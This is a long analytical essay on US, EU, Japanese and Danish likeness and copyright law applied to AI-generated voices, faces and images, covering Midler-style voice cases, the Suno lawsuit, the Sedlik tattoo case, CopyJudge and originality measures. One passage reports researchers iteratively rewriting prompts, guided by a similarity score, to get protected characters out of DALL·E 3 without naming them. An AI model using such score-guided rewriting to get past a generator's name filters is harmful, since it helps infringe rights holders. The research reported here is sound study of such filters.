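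The Japanese test depends on the purpose of the use, which a recording may not reveal, but the context in which the voice appears can help. Anyone who follows *Jujutsu Kaisen* would connect a deep-voiced narrator on an account called "Nanami" with Tsuda, and viewers often commented on the resemblance. The Tokyo Ticker reports that the Japan Actors' Union, in its guide to the ministry's draft, says a character's name can be enough to identify the actor who voices it, and that labelling a clone "AI" or "unofficial" doesn't make it lawful. A filter that checked only the audio would miss the account's name.

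### When a face is recognisable enough

For faces, American courts mainly consider whether people can identify the person. Section 3344 of the California Civil Code covers a photograph if someone looking at it with the naked eye could reasonably tell that it shows the person complaining. That person needn't be famous, although a famous person can usually claim more money.

Likeness protection can cover an inaccurate picture, even one that doesn't show the face clearly. *Newcombe v. Adolf Coors* (1998) concerned a beer advertisement with a drawing of an old-time baseball pitcher. The artist had worked from a newspaper photograph of Don Newcombe but changed the uniform and left the facial features indistinct. A federal appeals court held that a jury could still find Newcombe identifiable from his distinctive pitching stance.

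The same appeals court went further in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. The board made the robot recognisable as the show's hostess, Vanna White. The court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under section 3344, but it let her bring a common-law claim for the use of her identity.

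Under these cases, a single similarity score is a poor substitute for the legal test, which gives more weight to whether viewers recognize the person than to how closely the likeness matches. Viewers can identify someone from a police composite that is only a moderate likeness, and a face-matching program might give Samsung's robot a score near zero.

Whether a person is identifiable doesn't depend on intention as a *Midler* claim does, although intention can still affect the result. California's section 3344 requires a knowing use, but the state's common-law claim does not. New York's statute allows an injunction and ordinary damages without proof of knowledge, and the jury can add exemplary (punitive) damages if the use was knowing.

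New York's courts have also dealt with natural resemblance. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis objected to an advertisement that featured a professional look-alike, and the judge stopped it even though the face belonged to the model. The model remained free to show her face, but not to pose as Onassis to sell clothes. Likewise, an image generator can produce a face that belongs to no one, and the person who publishes it can still use it to suggest a real person.

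Freedom of expression limits the right to control one's likeness, so using a recognisable face isn't always unlawful. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether he had transformed their likeness into something new or merely reproduced it. A satirist who distorts a politician's face has a much better case, and news reporting also gets wide protection. A provider that sees only the finished portrait may not know whether it will be used for satire or merchandise.

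### Laws written for digital copies

Under newer laws, protection depends more on whether people will recognise a copy than on how someone made it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual". The definition includes simulations, so it covers the kind of imitation that fell outside section 3344 in Midler's case. Anyone who makes a voice or likeness available to the public is liable if they know the individual hasn't authorised it. The Act also applies to tools whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised copies, a description that would be hard to apply to a general image editor.

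The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States. The version reintroduced in Congress in April 2025 covers highly realistic digital replicas that are readily identifiable as a particular person, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. For now, people sue under state law. The musicians who sued the music generator Suno in August 2026 relied on the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, not a federal likeness right.

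Denmark's government chose instead to put the protection into copyright law. Its 2025 draft would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face or voice without consent, and would protect them for 50 years after death. It makes an exception for satire and parody. The government planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026.

All these measures mainly target publishing or distributing an imitation. A producer who makes a sound-alike in private and deletes it has probably violated none of them. A refusal policy that stops her at edit 15 applies before most of these laws would, to prevent a later use that may never happen.

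### Whether style is free

Lawyers and technology companies often say that nobody can copyright a style, because copyright protects the particular way an author expresses an idea and leaves the idea free for others. One court, for example, rejected a plaintiff's claim to own "the anime art style". If this were true without exception, a user could edit toward a living illustrator's style for as long as they liked, and only a provider's own rules could stop them.

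Sobel's *Elements of Style* (2024) argues that the slogan "copyright doesn't protect style" misdescribes American law. It begins with Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in the animation industry. In 2022 a Reddit user trained an image generator on 32 of her illustrations and posted the model for anyone to download. The model's pictures were composed differently from hers but obviously resembled them overall. Many people would say that the model had copied only her style and consider the question settled.

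Sobel concludes that "some of what we call style is copyrightable some of the time". He defines style as a "constellation of expressive choices" in a work or a group of works. An illustrator can't own large eyes, a muted palette or a soft outline, but a particular combination of such choices may be original enough for copyright to protect it, just as a combination of ordinary words in a poem may be.

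Some older cases support this. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a film poster imitated Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover, which shows Manhattan large in the foreground and the rest of the world small behind it. The judge treated style as one ingredient of expression and found infringement. But the poster also copied many details of the buildings and the layout, so the case doesn't show that an artist can win on style alone.

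Sobel's definition closely fits convergent editing. A user might ask for a softer outline, then larger eyes, then a muted palette, none of which anyone owns. If the finished combination is protected, that can't be detected from any single request. Even an output check could miss it if it compares the picture with only one earlier work at a time, since Sobel finds that courts sometimes recognise protected expression across several works together.

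Sobel doesn't offer a usable threshold, however, and he thinks the present law is erratic. Judges have to separate a picture into protected and unprotected parts, which they say they can't do well, and also judge its overall appeal by intuition. These two tasks conflict most over style. Sobel stresses that he is describing the law, not defending it, and he sees powerful arguments for narrower protection. His account implies that "it's only style" is an unsafe reason for a provider to approve an output, but not that most pictures in someone's manner infringe.

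### Musicians' names and Suno

Musicians are now trying to use the right of publicity to protect something close to style. In their *Class Action Complaint*, Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026) accuse Suno of building a music generator that uses musicians' names as a "retrieval key", so that a user who types a name gets a song, a written description and a picture that evoke the musician. The plaintiffs base their case on identity and don't claim that any song reproduces a recording. They also invoke Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which regulates the collection of data such as voiceprints.

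They describe several tests in which the prompt was only a name:

- "Guy Forsyth" produced a blues-rock song with a male singer, named after him.
- "Ed Calle", a saxophonist from Florida, produced Latin jazz with a picture of a saxophone and palm trees.
- "buddy guy" produced a slow Chicago blues whose vocals, the plaintiffs say, evoke Buddy Guy's timbre, register and phrasing.

The Buddy Guy example comes closest to the earlier voice cases, if listeners agree that there is a resemblance. Nobody could identify Ed Calle from a saxophone and palm trees alone. The other examples show that Suno's model associates names with genres and instruments, which is weaker than showing that it reproduces anyone's voice. The plaintiffs would answer that using the name is itself part of the wrong.

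Suno disputes most of this. The Tokyo Ticker, again citing Music Business Worldwide, lists four arguments from Suno's motion to dismiss: a prompt is the user's act, the system replaces artists' names with descriptions of genre, its training data has no field for artists' names, and the law doesn't protect style. Suno has also said publicly that filters block the use of specific artists' names as prompts. Isbell and colleagues reply that the filters are either missing or a pretext.

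Replacing a name with a description may prevent less imitation than Suno suggests, since image generators have produced famous characters from descriptions alone. Music may work differently, but if a description is specific enough to reproduce one singer's voice, leaving out the name makes little difference to a listener. If the description produces only "swampy mid-tempo blues", Suno has a good argument that it has given the user a genre.

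The case is at an early stage. On 24 November 2026 the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that added 16 artists and estates, including The Chicks, bringing the number of named plaintiffs to 20. Houghton (2026) reports in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that the complaint also targets Suno's v6 model, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music. The plaintiffs argue that a record label's licence covers recordings but not the artist's identity. They say that typing "Willie Colón" into v6 still produced trombone salsa, with his name in the lyrics.

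The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint", which had replaced the complaint Suno was challenging. Kelley did not rule on the merits, and Suno can challenge the amended complaint with a new motion. Houghton's description of Kelley as "keeping the case alive" makes the order sound more significant than it was.

### The tests side by side

| Target | Right | Test | Does deliberate imitation matter? |
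|---|---|---|---|
| Famous voice, California | Common-law right of publicity | Imitation of a distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product | Yes, the claimant must prove it |
| Voice or face, New York | Civil Rights Law | Use for advertising or trade without written consent | Not for ordinary damages; knowing use can add punitive ones |
| Voice or face, Tennessee | ELVIS Act | Readily identifiable as a particular person; simulations of a voice count | The publisher must know that the use is unauthorised |
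| Voice, Japan | Right of publicity | Use to exploit the person's commercial appeal | The purpose of the use matters |
| Face, California | Section 3344 and common law | People can identify the person | Section 3344 requires knowing use; common law does not |
| Sound recording, US | Federal copyright | Copying of the recorded sounds themselves | No, even a deliberate sound-alike is allowed |
| Artistic style, US | Copyright in particular expression | Substantial similarity to protected expression | Not by itself; the claimant must prove copying |
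| Musical identity called up by name | Publicity and biometric claims against Suno | Undecided | Undecided |

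## Substantial similarity and the finished work

In a US copyright case, the owner of a picture has to prove that the defendant copied it, which depends on how the defendant made the later work. The owner also has to prove unlawful appropriation, meaning that the later work is substantially similar to the protected expression in the original. People can copy without infringing if they take only ideas or other material that nobody owns. Courts decide unlawful appropriation by comparing the two works, so it is the part of copyright law closest to output-level review.

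### Filtering and the two tests

To decide whether one picture infringes another, courts filter out facts, ideas and the stock elements of a genre, then compare what remains. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court let a publisher take names and phone numbers from a rival's directory, because the rival had not created those facts and had only put them in alphabetical order. Photographs of people are harder to filter, because copyright protects the photographer's selection and arrangement of elements such as the sitter's features and pose, though not those elements in isolation.

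The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, compares works using two tests, and the copyright owner has to win on both. In the extrinsic test, a judge or jury filters out the unprotected elements and looks for objective similarities in the rest, sometimes with expert help. In the intrinsic test, a jury decides without experts whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel".

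The phrase "total concept and feel" comes from *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card* (1970). The messages on Roth's cards were too common to protect, but the court held that the words, lettering, drawings and layout together were original and that United had copied the combination.

### The Miles Davis tattoo

In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis making a "Shh!" gesture against a black background. Sedlik arranged Davis's fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, styled his hair, chose his clothes and set the lighting. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, offered a friend a free tattoo of Davis. The friend sent Sedlik's photograph to Von Drachenberg's assistant as a reference for the tattoo.

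The Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) describes how Von Drachenberg made a tattoo from a photograph. She traced the photograph, turned the tracing into a stencil, transferred the stencil to her friend's arm and drew guidelines over it. Then she shaded by hand, with the photograph hanging beside her. The freehand shading made up 99% of the tattoo.

Sedlik sued, and a jury heard the case in January 2024. It considered the tattoo, the traced sketch and eight social media posts. Four of the posts included the photograph itself, so Von Drachenberg conceded that they were substantially similar. The jury found that those four were fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying. After inspecting the tattoo on the friend's arm, the jury found that the tattoo, the sketch and the other four posts were not substantially similar to the photograph.

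Sedlik appealed, and in January 2026 three judges upheld the verdict. Nobody disputed that Von Drachenberg had copied, but to overturn the verdict, Sedlik had to show that the evidence allowed only one reasonable conclusion, in his favour, on both tests. The judges would not second-guess the jury's impression of concept and feel. That defeated his claim, so they never applied the extrinsic test.

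Two of the three judges, Kim McLane Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, agreed that precedent required this result but wrote separately to say that the precedent was wrong. They thought the tattoo did infringe. Johnstone noted that it shared the photograph's finger pose, expression, hair, light and shadow, and angle of view, all of which Sedlik had chosen. Von Drachenberg had left out details such as Sedlik's reflection in Davis's eyes and had changed some waves in his hair. Johnstone gave these differences little weight, because a plagiarist can't excuse copying by pointing to the parts he didn't copy. Von Drachenberg's own shop had advertised the tattoo as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

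Wardlaw mainly objected that the intrinsic test conflicts with the Copyright Act, which says copyright never extends to a concept. A work's "feel" may also come from elements that nobody owns. She added that untrained observers may miss a similarity between works in different media, such as a photograph and a tattoo. She would drop the question of "concept and feel" and concentrate on filtering.

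Johnstone traced how the intrinsic test had changed. In the 1970s, jurors used it to judge whether one work had taken another's combination of elements, as in the greeting-card case. By 1990 the court had moved nearly everything that could be analysed, including the arrangement of elements, into the extrinsic test, and the intrinsic test became little more than an impression. He also thought it favoured defendants. A judge can throw out a weak claim before trial under the extrinsic test, but an owner with a strong claim almost always has to persuade a jury. If the jury wrongly finds infringement, an appeals court can correct it by filtering, but the Ninth Circuit has never reversed a finding of no infringement under the intrinsic test.

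One argument for asking ordinary people is that most pictures are made for them. Another is that an expert who takes a picture apart can overlook the combination of elements, which the greeting-card decision protected. But Wardlaw's proposal would keep that protection, because a filtering test can treat an original arrangement as a protected element.

On 9 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the January opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of its judges. At the hearing in late September, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to end the intrinsic test. They had apparently not ruled by early December. Until they do, trial courts in the western states must still use both tests, which come from older decisions.

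Scholars don't agree on the outcome either. Johnstone quoted law professor Bruce Boyden, who has written that copyright scholars almost universally consider "total concept and feel" a horrible test. Yet IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026) lists one brief that Boyden and Zahr Said filed in support of neither party and another in which a group of copyright scholars supported Von Drachenberg.

### Recognisable elements in European law

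A month before the panel's opinion, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected overall impression as the test for copyright infringement. National courts had asked it what the law required in two lawsuits by furniture makers against retailers. One maker said the Swedish group Mio sold dining tables very similar to its own, and the other said the German retailer konektra offered an identical modular furniture system.

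According to the CJEU's summary, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), a national court must determine whether the later object reproduces creative elements of the earlier work "in a recognisable manner". Whether the two objects make the same overall visual impression is irrelevant, as is how original the earlier work is, once it is original enough for protection.

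Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that overall impression belongs to the separate law of registered and unregistered designs. In copyright, copying even a fairly small part of a work can infringe if that part expresses the author's own creative choices. The commentary objects that it is unclear whose perception determines what is "recognisable". It also criticises the court for taking the word from a dispute over sound recordings, which the law protects as investments whether or not they are original, without explaining why it should apply to creative works.

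Sedlik would probably have done better under the European test. Anyone comparing the tattoo with the photograph can recognise the arranged fingers and the lighting, and the jury's view of the overall feel would not have mattered. But the test doesn't always favour owners. A table that looks like an earlier one because both are round, pale and plain wouldn't infringe if it reproduced none of the earlier designer's creative choices.

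### What this means for a series of edits

Both the American and the European tests compare one work with another, regardless of how many steps led from one to the other or how large each step was. Suppose a user starts with a generic portrait of a trumpeter and reaches the composition of Sedlik's photograph through thirty small edits. If the user was copying, the thirtieth picture is as similar to the photograph as it would have been if a single request had produced it.

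The same rule can help a user who starts from a copy and moves away. Another user might upload Sedlik's photograph and change the hands, the expression, the lighting and the camera angle. If only the idea of a musician asking for silence remains, the finished picture doesn't infringe, even though the user began with the photograph. The tattoo is a weaker example because it stayed so close to the original that two judges thought the jury had got it wrong.

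Turning the photograph into a watercolour alters its feel but keeps Sedlik's choices, such as the fingers, the light and the angle. A jury applying the intrinsic test might see a different work, as the jury in Sedlik's case apparently did. Under the European test, or the filtering test that Wardlaw prefers, the watercolour would still risk infringing. A user who wanted to move away from the photograph would do better to change those choices than to change the medium.

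Substantial similarity is one half of a copyright claim, and a reviewer who has the output and the right reference work can judge it on the same evidence a court would use. The earlier turns help show whether the user copied, which is a separate question. They can also help a reviewer find the reference work, for instance when the user uploaded it in the first turn.

### Copies made along the way

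Even if a finished work doesn't infringe copyright, copies made while producing it can. US copyright covers making copies as well as selling them, and a saved image file is a copy. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade had copied Sega's code to learn how to make games that would run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held that such intermediate copying can infringe whether or not the finished product does. It then ruled that Accolade's copying was fair use, because copying was the only way to study the parts of the code that copyright doesn't protect.

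If a user uploads Sedlik's photograph and gradually changes it, versions 2 and 3 may be close copies even if version 30 is not. Each close copy would need its own excuse, such as fair use or a licence. The jury in the tattoo case likewise gave separate answers for the sketch, the tattoo and each post. Its answer for the sketch is hard to explain, since Von Drachenberg had traced it from the photograph.

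If every version is on file, the law on intermediate copies supports more frequent output-level review but gives little support to trajectory-level review. A reviewer can compare each intermediate version with the photograph by itself, without adding up the edits. Checking every output would catch version 2, which a check of only the exported version would miss.

A provider that blocked every close intermediate version would, however, stop some users before they reached a lawful result. A user who uploads the photograph to transform it has to go through versions that resemble it. A court could consider the purpose of those versions under fair use, with the final picture as evidence, but a provider deciding at turn 2 can't see that picture because it doesn't exist yet.

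### CopyJudge

An output check that runs on every version needs software to make the comparison. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, tried to automate a court's reasoning with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images. The system takes a generated picture and the copyrighted picture that it may resemble, and processes them in stages:

1. One copy of the model describes both pictures in terms of composition, colour, theme and other elements.
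2. Another removes the elements that copyright probably doesn't protect, such as common patterns and generic ideas.
3. Three more copies score the similarity of what is left from 0 to 1, with a confidence level and reasons. They read one another's answers and may revise their own, for up to five rounds, until their scores are close together.
4. A final copy reads the result of the debate and gives a single score. The system labels the picture infringing if the score is above a threshold.

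The models also see examples of picture pairs that people have scored, so that they can imitate human ratings.

Liu and colleagues used 4,000 picture pairs from D-Rep, a collection of pairs that people rated from 0 to 5 for similarity, as test data. They counted a rating of 4 or more as infringement. They also made two small test sets, one from ten cartoon characters and one from ten artworks. For each character or artwork, they picked one infringing and one non-infringing picture from each of three image generators, which gave 60 pictures in each set.

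The table shows how often CopyJudge and two programs that detect copied images, SSCD and PDF-Emb, agreed with these labels. PDF-Emb had been trained on 36,000 examples from D-Rep. The last row is a baseline calculated from the published scores, which imply that about 27% of the D-Rep pairs counted as infringing.

| Method | D-Rep | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyJudge | 75.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
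| PDF-Emb | 79.9% | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| SSCD | 43.7% | 58.3% | 90.0% |
| Never flagging anything | about 73% | 50% | 50% |

On D-Rep, CopyJudge was right only slightly more often than a program that never flagged anything. That comparison is a little unfair because the researchers set each program's threshold to maximize F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rather than accuracy. But CopyJudge did poorly on F1 too. The published figures imply that it caught about 47% of the pairs labelled infringing and that about 45% of the pairs it flagged were false alarms.

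It did much better on characters and artworks, where it was wrong on five and four pictures out of 60. Those pictures were probably easier, since the researchers had chosen them as examples of infringement or non-infringement. Its lead over SSCD on artworks was only two pictures. Liu and colleagues also seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same pictures they tested the programs on, which would make all the programs look more accurate than they would be on new pictures.

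A smaller experiment tested which parts of the system helped. On 200 D-Rep pairs, GPT-4o alone agreed with the labels 73.7% of the time, and the complete system 78.5%. Adding either the filtering steps or the human-scored examples alone raised agreement to 76.5%. The examples raised F1 from 42.4 to 48.4, while filtering raised it only to 44.8. The human-scored examples therefore helped at least as much as the filtering steps, which imitate the legal procedure.

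The bigger difficulty is that D-Rep's raters judged how much one picture replicated another, and no court had decided any of the pairs. A rating of 4 out of 5 is a sensible stand-in for infringement, but nobody filtered out unprotected elements to produce it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of suitable human labels makes the system hard to evaluate fully. Newer models would probably match the ratings more closely than GPT-4o did, but the ratings still wouldn't be legal judgements.

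Liu and colleagues also showed that a similarity score can guide a user toward a target. To get protected characters from DALL·E 3 without naming them, they had a model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, strengthening the infringing details until CopyJudge's score passed a set level. Rewriting prompts to lower the score instead brought the average for cartoon characters down from 0.78 to 0.55, though CopyJudge was used both to guide the rewriting and to measure the result. A provider that displayed such a score after every edit would give users the same help in approaching a target.

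### Measuring how distinctive a work is

CopyJudge uses a language model to judge which elements are generic. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, propose measuring how generic they are instead. Their method starts from the US legal principle that more original works are protected against a wider range of copying. Mickey Mouse, for example, has strong protection because he looks so different from an ordinary drawing of a mouse.

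To estimate the originality of a picture c, they give an image generator a general description x, such as "a mouse", and collect n pictures, y₁ to yₙ. The estimate is the average distance between c and those pictures:

Originality(c | x) ≈ (1/n) · Σ d(c, yᵢ)

The distance d between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent their content. A picture at distances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 from three pictures of ordinary mice has an originality of 0.7.

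The researchers tested the measure on one picture of Nintendo's Mario and one of Winnie the Pooh, using the image generator SDXL and five descriptions of each character. Both pictures generally scored higher than the generator's typical outputs, especially when the description was vague. This shows that the measure gives sensible results for two famous characters, but not whether its scores match people's views of infringement.

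The score also depends heavily on the description. Pooh is distinctive compared with "a bear", but much less so compared with "a chubby, golden-yellow bear with a red shirt". If a provider monitoring a series of edits uses everything the user has asked for so far as the baseline, the character will seem less and less original as the user gets closer to it. Using the first, general request as the baseline would avoid this and would require keeping only one earlier turn.

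Chiba-Okabe and Su use the measure mainly to avoid resemblance. Their system generates several pictures for each request and shows the user only the one closest on average to the others, which is usually the most generic. The method fails when the generator has learned to connect an ordinary phrase with one character, as SDXL apparently has with "Italian plumber" and Mario.

Suppose that eight of ten pictures show Mario and the other two show different plumbers. Each Mario is at a distance of 0.1 from every other Mario and 0.7 from the other two plumbers, which are 0.5 apart. A Mario's average distance from the other nine pictures is (7 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.7)/9, or about 0.23. For each of the other two plumbers, it is (8 × 0.7 + 0.5)/9, or about 0.68, so the software would choose a Mario as the most generic plumber.

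To reduce this risk, the researchers add the prompt rewriting and negative prompts that He and colleagues tested, but they rewrite each request in several ways. On the same set of characters, the combined system produced less than half as many protected characters as those two methods alone when users gave the characters' names, and almost none when users gave only descriptions. Like the earlier tests, these tests assumed the right negative prompt was available.

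### Whether one number can stand for the test

A refusal policy that runs automatically needs a cutoff, like the 0.80 in the narrator example. For copyright, a single score of overall resemblance can be wrong in either direction. A picture may match an earlier one almost everywhere and still not infringe if it copies only stock elements. Wardlaw quoted another appeals court's warning that jurors find this hard to see when, say, 90% of one work is a copy of the other. If a user put one recognisable figure from a painting in the corner of a busy street scene, the overall score would be low, but copying that figure alone could infringe.

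Filtering before scoring, as CopyJudge does, should reduce both errors. But the right cutoff also depends on which law applies. In the United States, a more distinctive work has broader protection, so a provider could reasonably set a lower cutoff for Mickey Mouse than for a plain cartoon mouse. The EU court has ruled out that adjustment. Chiba-Okabe and Su's measure would therefore be relevant to infringement in the United States but not in the EU, where it could at most help to show whether the earlier work was original enough for protection.

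Cutoffs don't transfer between programs either. A score of 0.8 from CopyJudge is a language model's rating, while 0.8 from a program that compares embeddings measures how close two embeddings are. Each program's cutoff needs to be calibrated against examples that people have judged, and people disagree about the examples. If 60% of reasonable observers would call a picture substantially similar, any yes-or-no answer contradicts at least 40% of them, however accurate the software is. A cutoff that blocked the tattoo for its similarity to Sedlik's photograph would contradict the jury, and one that allowed it would contradict Wardlaw and Johnstone.

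A provider can still choose a cutoff, as long as it treats the number as its own rule about acceptable risk and not as a finding of infringement. It could also make better use of disagreement between models than CopyJudge, which has its three models debate until their scores nearly match and so hides their initial differences. If the models first scored a picture 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the spread would be a useful warning that the case is disputed, but an average of 0.6 would conceal it.

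## Access, independent creation and the record of how a work was made

Two pictures can be identical without either infringing. In *Feist*, the US Supreme Court imagined two poets who, unaware of each other, compose identical poems, and said that both poems would be original. A copyright owner therefore has to prove copying. Defendants rarely admit to it, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the earlier work and the later work's resemblance to it.

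### How courts infer copying

American courts still use the reasoning in *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946). The songwriter Ira Arnstein claimed that Cole Porter had taken "Don't Fence Me In", "Begin the Beguine" and other hits from his own compositions. Judge Jerome Frank treated access and resemblance as evidence to weigh together. If the works have nothing in common, access cannot prove copying. If the copyright owner has no evidence of access, the resemblance must be so striking that it rules out independent creation. When there is evidence of both access and resemblance, a jury decides whether the resemblance is a coincidence.

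Frank thought the resemblances too slight to prove copying by themselves. But one of Arnstein's pieces had sold more than a million copies, so Porter might have heard it, and Frank sent the case to a jury, which found for Porter. Charles Cronin, who runs an online archive of music copyright disputes, thinks the songs share only an occasional similar motif.

In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), the resemblance was much stronger and the evidence of access much weaker. Ronald Selle wrote "Let It End" in one day in 1975, played it two or three times around Chicago with his band and sent it to eleven music companies. Eight returned it and three never replied. He later recognised his tune in the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love". A music professor testified that 24 of the 34 notes in Selle's first eight bars exactly matched notes in the Bee Gees' song, and that the two songs could not have been written independently.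 When Maurice Gibb heard Selle's melody in court, he mistook it for his own.

The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeals court agreed. Selle had shown only a bare possibility that the Bee Gees had heard his song. The Bee Gees also had a tape of themselves composing their song in a studio near Paris, working out the tune by humming and singing while a keyboard player followed. The tape seemed to miss the very beginning, but it recorded them putting the notes and lyrics together bit by bit. Cronin notes that other courts and writers have criticised the decision as too hard on plaintiffs, since it suggests that no degree of similarity can make up for such weak evidence of access.

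### Copying without knowing it

George Harrison also composed "My Sweet Lord" gradually and in good faith, but he lost when the owner of "He's So Fine", a 1962 song by the Chiffons, sued over it. Both songs repeat one short phrase four times, then a second phrase three or four times, with the same small ornament in the same place. The phrases were common, but even Harrison's expert had never come across them in that sequence elsewhere.

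In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), Judge Richard Owen described how George Harrison wrote "My Sweet Lord". Harrison played two chords backstage in Copenhagen while his group sang "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" over them. He developed the idea for a week, then finished the song in a London studio, but couldn't remember how the crucial notes had arisen. Harrison knew "He's So Fine", which had been number one in the United States for five weeks and a hit in England. Owen believed that Harrison hadn't copied it deliberately. He concluded that Harrison had tried different possibilities until he found a combination that pleased him because he subconsciously remembered it. Owen ruled that this was infringement even though the copying was subconscious.

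The Bee Gees and Harrison both composed in much the same way, trying phrases and keeping the ones they liked. The tape of the Bee Gees working in small, honest steps helped them because nobody could show that Selle's song had ever reached them. A similar tape of Harrison would have shown only that he meant no harm. A user who keeps choosing the picture that "looks right" has the same problem as Harrison if the picture looks right because they have seen it before.

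### More access does not lower the bar

For decades, courts in the western United States also applied an "inverse ratio rule", under which an owner who proved a high degree of access needed less similarity to win. The Ninth Circuit ended the rule in *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020). The estate of the guitarist Randy Wolfe claimed that Led Zeppelin had taken the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" from Wolfe's song "Taurus". Led Zeppelin's guitarist, Jimmy Page, testified that he owned the album with "Taurus" on it, according to the National Law Review. The jury found that the band had access to the song but had not infringed its copyright.

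The estate argued that the judge should have told the jury about the inverse ratio rule, but the appeals court abolished the rule. IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Alters Its Approach to Assessing Copyright Infringement* (2020) quotes the court as saying that the rule is not in the copyright statute, "defies logic" and creates uncertainty. Access still helps to prove that someone copied, but it has no bearing on whether they took too much.

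A refusal policy could easily bring the old rule back. Suppose a provider lowered its similarity cutoff from 0.80 to 0.70 whenever a user had uploaded the protected work. The upload is excellent evidence that any resemblance comes from copying, but it doesn't change how much of the protected work is in a picture that scores 0.75. The provider might have other reasons for a lower cutoff, such as expecting the next edit to go further, but it couldn't use copyright law to justify one.

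Access has also become harder to define now that almost everything is online. In *Woodland v. Hill*, the model Rodney Woodland accused the rapper Lil Nas X (Montero Hill) of copying photographs that Woodland had posted on Instagram. IP Update reports that the court saw only a "bare possibility" of access in both men's use of Instagram. Woodland had not plausibly alleged that Hill followed him, liked his posts or otherwise interacted with them. An editing log that begins with an upload of the photograph would show the access that Woodland could not establish.

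### Showing independent creation

In the United States, the owner has to prove copying, and a defendant can answer with evidence of independent creation. The Court of Justice of the European Union discussed the same defence in the furniture cases of December 2025. According to the Dutch law firm De Brauw's *CJEU delivers landmark ruling on copyright protection for works of applied art* (2025), a designer who proves independent creation does not infringe, but a theoretical possibility of independent creation is not enough. The court has to decide from all the circumstances whether it happened, so a designer with dated drafts is much better off than one who can only argue that similar designs are common.

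Software companies developed clean-room design to produce evidence of independent creation in advance. One team studies a rival's product and writes down what it does. A second team, which has never seen the product, builds a compatible one from that description. The description includes the product's ideas but not its protected expression, so any resemblance should be a coincidence or a result of the task itself.

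A clean room can also serve as an experiment. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), Intel accused NEC of copying the microcode, or low-level instructions, in its processors. NEC hired an engineer to write new microcode without access to Intel's. His version resembled Intel's too, and the judge took this as strong evidence that the job's requirements had caused the similarities. One could test a generative system the same way, by checking what the same user would have made with a model that had never been exposed to the work.

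### When the model has seen the work and the user has not

In the older cases, the same person remembered the earlier work and chose the later one. An image generator can separate these roles. A user whose ordinary words produce Mario may never have seen him, while the model was trained on thousands of pictures of him.

Harrison's case contains a partial precedent. The singer Billy Preston made the first recording of "My Sweet Lord" and may have invented the second phrase and the ornament himself. When Owen questioned him, Harrison agreed that all he really knew was that Preston had sung the notes that way, that it worked, and that he himself had kept it. Owen held that it made no difference if Preston had composed part of the song. Someone who keeps a generator's output is in much the position Harrison described, although Harrison, unlike our user, had also heard "He's So Fine".

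The computer scientist Aloni Cohen, in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), thinks the user has access in such a case, "by way of the model". He notes that copyright infringement generally requires neither knowledge nor intention, so the user may be liable even for accidental infringement. Cohen thinks this can be unjust, because users have no reliable way to check whether an output infringes. Some of the legal scholars he cites would require some element of volition or causation before holding a user responsible.

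Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs answered the question more directly in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024). Japanese law asks whether the later work depends on the earlier one, much as American law asks about copying. The guidance distinguishes three cases:

- The user knew the earlier work. If the output is similar, the user depended on it. Uploading the work or typing its title is clear evidence of this, and an owner can also rely on the user's opportunity to see the work or on a very close resemblance.
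- The user didn't know the work, but the developer trained the model on it. Courts should normally presume dependence. The user can rebut this with facts such as technical safeguards that stop the model from reproducing the creative expression in its training data.
- The user didn't know the work and the training data didn't include it. The resemblance is a coincidence, and there is no infringement.

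In the second case, an owner can obtain an order to stop the use without proving fault, but must prove intention or negligence to get damages. The guidance doesn't bind Japanese courts, but its approach is sensible because it protects the owner against continued use without punishing someone who couldn't have known.

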